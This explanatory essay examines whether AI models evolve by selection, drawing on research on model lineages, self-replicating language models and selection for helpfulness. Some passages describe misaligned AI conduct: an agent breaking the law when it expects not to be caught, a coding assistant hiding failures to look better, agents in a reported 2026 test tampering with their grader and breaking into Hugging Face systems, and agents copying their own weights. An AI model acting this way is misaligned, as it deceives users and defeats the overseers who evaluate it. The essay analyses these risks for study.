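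Training tends to make models more alike, since those that learn the same task from the same data approach the same solution. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) proposes deliberately adding random changes to a group of trained models. He proves that these changes can't help, on average, if the task stays the same, because each one moves a model away from the best settings. But if the task changes unpredictably, one of the altered models may happen to suit the new conditions. More weight can then go to whichever models in the group have recently been accurate.

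In tests on simple artificial prediction problems, the best model after a change came from the altered group about 80 per cent of the time. The plants that kept a few ordinary roots through the dry years were similarly protected against a change in conditions. As in the field, the amount of variation matters. Kruijssen found that the method works best when the models drift about as fast as the environment does. A developer would have to estimate that rate while the environment was changing.

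## Whether AI models form an evolving population

Companies and hobbyists release AI models, people use some and ignore others, and developers build new models from the ones that did well. Nobody sets a general rule for which models survive, as an experimenter does for programs in an evolutionary search. Some researchers conclude that AI models already evolve by natural selection, or soon will.

### Variation, selection and inheritance among AI models

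Released models differ in their abilities, size, price and training data, and in which requests they refuse. Users choose which models to use, developers choose which to build on, and nobody has the budget to train or run every model.

Users may also imitate one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of 512 users who each choose a model and a general way of instructing it. A user compares results with a random peer and may copy the peer's choices, so a model can spread without anyone changing it. The chance of copying is 50 per cent if both did equally well, 73 per cent if the peer is one point ahead and 27 per cent if the peer is one point behind. Because new variants keep appearing, the population fluctuates around a favoured choice and never settles on one.

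A new model can inherit from an old one in several ways. Developers can copy the old model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and fine-tune them by training the copy further on a smaller set of examples. They can also train a new model on an old one's output, a method called distillation. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier code, data and designs.

What counts as an individual is less clear. Suppose one company runs a million copies of a single model, while another runs a thousand copies of each of 100 models. The first company has the larger population only if each running copy counts as an individual. But its million copies are identical, so selection cannot favor some over others.

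AI models seem to meet Lewontin's three conditions, at least loosely. The main dispute is over which traits will spread, which the conditions don't specify.

### Hendrycks's prediction

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they aim to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene that led males to spare these cubs would soon die out.

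The argument's first premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The second is that selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because competition pushes companies and armed forces to give AI systems more freedom and to weaken their safety measures.

Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agents not to break the law and another that tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also break the law when they expect to get away with it. If breaking the law sometimes gives an advantage, the second company does better and others copy its agents. Similarly, a system may spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI systems could eventually pass within minutes, which would leave people little time to respond.

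Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, writing in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026, also expect AI to undergo Darwinian evolution.

In the example of the two companies, which one has the advantage depends heavily on the surroundings. Suppose an illegal shortcut saves $1 million and the authorities catch one company in ten. On average, the shortcut pays if the fine is below $10 million and loses money if it is higher. Unlike lions, companies face such penalties, and people set the fines and decide how hard to look for offenders, so they can change which agents have the advantage.

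### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed.

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian. They place AI development some way from the clearest cases.

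| | Clearest cases of Darwinian evolution | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Undirected and mostly small | Engineers plan many of them, and some are large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Often from many models, including rivals' |
| Selection | Nobody guides it | Developers, customers and regulators guide it |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard AI models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to release and which to use for the next version. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people may build AI weapons just as they breed fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they copied themselves and competed without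 human supervision.

One objection is that nobody controls a market as a whole, so competition could produce AI systems that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made flying safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and a bad accident can help bankrupt an airline. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its designers understand it less well. But breeders who didn't understand genetics, and who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, still controlled which plants to grow.

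The comparison with aviation is weaker where customers can't see what they are getting. Suppose one coding assistant fixes 80 per cent of bugs and reports every failure. Another fixes 75 per cent but hides some failures, so it appears to fix 85 per cent. Users who go by appearances will choose the second, and developers may build on it. Selection would then favour concealment, even though people did all the selecting and neither assistant had any interest in its own survival.

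Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would need selfish aims already in order to deceive its selectors, so deception can't explain where those aims came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection will produce a drive for power. It doesn't cover a coding assistant, which could mislead users without having selfish aims if they can't check its work.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

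Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on the site and built family trees from the parents that uploaders had listed. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, but only two have children of their own. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations long.

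Laufer and colleagues treated each model's labels and description as its DNA. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, which is evidence of inheritance. But siblings were more alike than parents and children, which random mutation wouldn't produce. Suppose a parent has ten labels and three of them change in each child. If the changes are random, two siblings will share about five labels with each other, while each shares seven with the parent. If the changes are the same in every child, siblings will share all ten labels with each other and still share seven with the parent.

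| Trait | How often or how much it changed | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | In 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs | From commercial or restrictive terms to more open ones |
| Task | In 23% of pairs | From basic processing, through generating text, to classification |
| Languages | Children list fewer | Towards English only |
| Documentation | About half as long as the parent's | Towards automatically generated text |

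Licences can be ranked so that 84 per cent of licence changes go in the same direction along the ranking, and tasks can be ranked so that 95 per cent of task changes do. Some of the new licences may break the terms of the old ones. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

These figures show variation and inheritance more clearly than selection. When someone fine-tunes a model and gives it a looser licence, the change happens between parent and child, so it belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation. Selection on licences would require models with looser licences to have more children because of those licences, which Laufer and colleagues didn't test.

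Inheritance is also quite unreliable for some traits. If 15 per cent of the children of models with a particular licence lose it, and no children of other models switch to it, models with that licence would need about 18 per cent more children than their rivals to keep their share. This is the same reasoning as for the error threshold.

But fine-tuned models may inherit weights much more faithfully than labels. A model can keep most of its parent's abilities and have a different licence. Changes to the website's forms could also have altered what people reported about their models.

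### Whole models as organisms

Training a model and selecting among finished models are separate processes. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) compares a training run to an organism's development and the finished model to the organism. Fine-tuning, distillation and training a successor count as reproduction, and changes to the design or data count as mutations. Lineages of models could therefore evolve by selection even if gradient descent isn't selection.

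The two processes can also favour different abilities. Language models first learn to predict the next word, but developers keep the models that do well in tests and with users. Suppose a model can't tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and the difference affects only one word in a million. At that word, the model gives two candidates equal probability, while a model that could tell the proofs apart would predict the right one with certainty. The first model's inability raises its loss by one bit at that word, or a millionth of a bit per word on average, so training may never correct it. A mathematician who needs valid proofs will notice the problem much sooner and may switch to another model.

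Selection among lineages could preserve abilities that training on text tends to miss. Dalla Riva tested the theory with very small models trained on translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Selection reduced these models' errors slightly but persistently over the generations.

The theory assumes that a model's success doesn't depend on which other models exist, and that the tasks stay roughly the same. Dalla Riva says these assumptions fit small laboratory populations better than commercial markets. A company's model can lose users because a rival's model improved, even if its own quality hasn't changed. As in the prisoner's dilemma, selection doesn't necessarily improve a population when success depends on what others do.

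### Language models that copy themselves

Selection among commercial models always involves people. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, removed them from the process by giving tiny language models a way to reproduce:

1. A model produces a string of text, its genome.
2. A computer runs the genome as a program, which builds a new model and trains it on the same genome.
3. The new model produces the genome in turn, sometimes with errors, and the cycle repeats.

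The errors are the mutations. Most were fatal at first, so Hintze added 48 short lines that together set features such as the model's size and how fast it learned. An error in one of these lines changed the model only slightly.

Hintze then started a population of 100 from a model that was deliberately poor at copying. Every model had the same amount of computing, so those that needed less for training could leave more offspring. After 16 generations, exact copying had risen from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations caused this rise, one that made the network larger and one that made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. The population had nearly died out early on, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of the first three generations after the start.

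The definition of success strongly affected the outcome. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they needed to reproduce, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Another experiment followed a single lineage. At each step, one parent produced 20 offspring, and the best scorer that could reproduce became the next parent. The task was to steer a simulated agent to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A table of 64 letters controlled the agent, and each letter had 12 possible values, which allowed about 10⁶⁹ tables. The lineage reached a perfect score at step 107, after about 2,100 offspring. Because there was only one parent at a time, this is further evidence that cumulative selection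 doesn't need a large population, though siblings competed at every step. An ordinary program that mutated the same table improved about as fast, so the language model gave the search no special advantage.

Parts of the genome that were not under selection deteriorated with repeated copying, as in the Avida experiment. One lineage started with 100 facts and could answer questions about only 84 of them after 300 steps. Another carried a short story, which lost its title and 40 per cent of its length.

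A language model with access to its own files can reproduce much more easily by copying its weights exactly. But a lineage of exact copies can't evolve, so Hintze added random changes to the weights in 400 populations. Average accuracy on the falling-block task rose only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, and 12 others stopped evolving because a mutation had disabled the line of code that made the changes. Models with that mutation spread because none of their offspring had harmful changes, so selection removed the variation that further adaptation needed.

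These models had at most about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze also tested whether a real language model with 600 million parameters, still very small by current standards, could teach a successor by generating its training text. After two days on a powerful chip, the successor reproduced the genome well, but on standard tests it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Making 100 better successors would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

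Hintze concludes that large models can't feasibly reproduce by teaching for now. The four and a half years reflect a small budget, since 100 cards could do the same work in about 16 days. But larger models would cost far more, and Hintze expects each generation to lose more of what the first one knew. Copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy on data that also varies and passes to the next generation might avoid both problems, but Hintze didn't test this combination.

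### When selection favours helping people

The English writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this idea with a model in which each AI copy either uses all its income to make more copies or spends a fraction c on helping people.

In each cycle, there is a probability p that a failure hits every copy in a lineage at once, perhaps because of a fault in the weights they share. Suppose that the lineage can't repair itself and people restore only helpful copies. If a share f of the copies help, the lineage multiplies by fh after a failure and by m(1 − fc) in a normal cycle, where h and m are constants. Its long-run growth rate is

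p ln(fh) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − fc))

which is highest when f = p/c.

Helping lets a lineage survive failures but slows its growth between them. If failures happen in 2 per cent of cycles and helping takes a tenth of a copy's income, selection favours a lineage in which 20 per cent of the copies help. A lineage that never helped would grow faster until the first failure wiped it out, and it would have only a 13 per cent chance of going 100 cycles without one. A lineage in which every copy helped would grow about 5 per cent more slowly per cycle than the mixed one.

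The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to the same example under other conditions.

| How people respond | The lineage's ability to repair itself | Copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| Restore only helpful copies | None | 20% |
| Restore 95% of helpful copies and 5% of others | None | 15% |
| Restore 85% of helpful copies and 15% of others | None | None |
| Restore only helpful copies | A tenth of people's | 10% |
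| Restore only helpful copies | A quarter of people's | None |
| Restore 90% of helpful copies and 10% of others, and in normal cycles reward the same shares with an extra 12.5% of normal income | Any | All |

The last row is the closest to a market in which customers pay more for AI services that help them. Selection favours always helping if rB ≥ c, where B is the reward as a fraction of normal income and r is the difference between helpful and unhelpful copies' chances of getting it. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with r in place of relatedness.

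Selection does not favour a lineage for producing benefits that every lineage shares. If an AI system makes a whole country richer, its rivals gain customers too, but only the helpful system has spent resources to bring this about. So market forces favour AI behaviour that benefits people when they can recognise it and reward the systems responsible.

Lo and Zhao give several reasons why this might not last. If a lineage can get more protection from spending its income on its own repairs than on helping, selection starts to favor self-repair. As AI copies multiply, they may also have to share a fixed amount of human support, so each gets less. Finally, checking how AI systems behave takes resources, and people who don't check may benefit just as much.

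In the model, people who check have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. This is the least convincing part of the model, because it treats checking as an inherited trait that changes over human generations, whereas a government can require safety tests within a few years. But it also doesn't take generations for companies and countries to leave the checking to others.

Even if AI keeps helping people, it may not help enough for them to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful AI activity reduces human population growth, and that this effect grows as AI becomes more abundant. In one version, at least 32 per cent of AI activity has to be helpful for people to survive in the long run. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations 52 per cent of the time. Early failures helped people by slowing AI's growth. If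 AI can't repair itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers collapse as human support declines. These results depend on the assumed harm, so they aren't forecasts.

A weak penalty for unhelpfulness doesn't change an AI system's behaviour, but if evaluators make mistakes, a very strong one can make appearing helpful or evading the evaluation a better strategy than being helpful. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. These agents hadn't evolved over generations of selection, but their behaviour shows that evasion is a realistic response to a test. Lo and Zhao also find that helpfulness established by penalties fades once they end, unless people keep rewarding it.

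### Which conditions depend on people

AI models already vary and spread at different rates, and developers carry over much of what worked into new models. Models also interact, since they compete for users and developers train some models on others' output. All of this will probably continue while companies compete to improve their models.

Reproduction without human approval is mostly missing among AI models. Researchers have shown that AI agents can copy their own weights, but a copy needs a computer to run on, and its lineage cannot evolve without variation. Companies could unintentionally supply both if they let AI systems train and deploy their successors and pay for computing with money the systems earn. People can still refuse or limit each of these permissions.

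People also influence which traits spread by deciding what to measure and reward. An independent tester may be able to detect that a coding assistant is hiding failures when a customer can't, and published results would let honest assistants gain users. The tests would need to change regularly, because otherwise developers may keep the models that are best at passing them.
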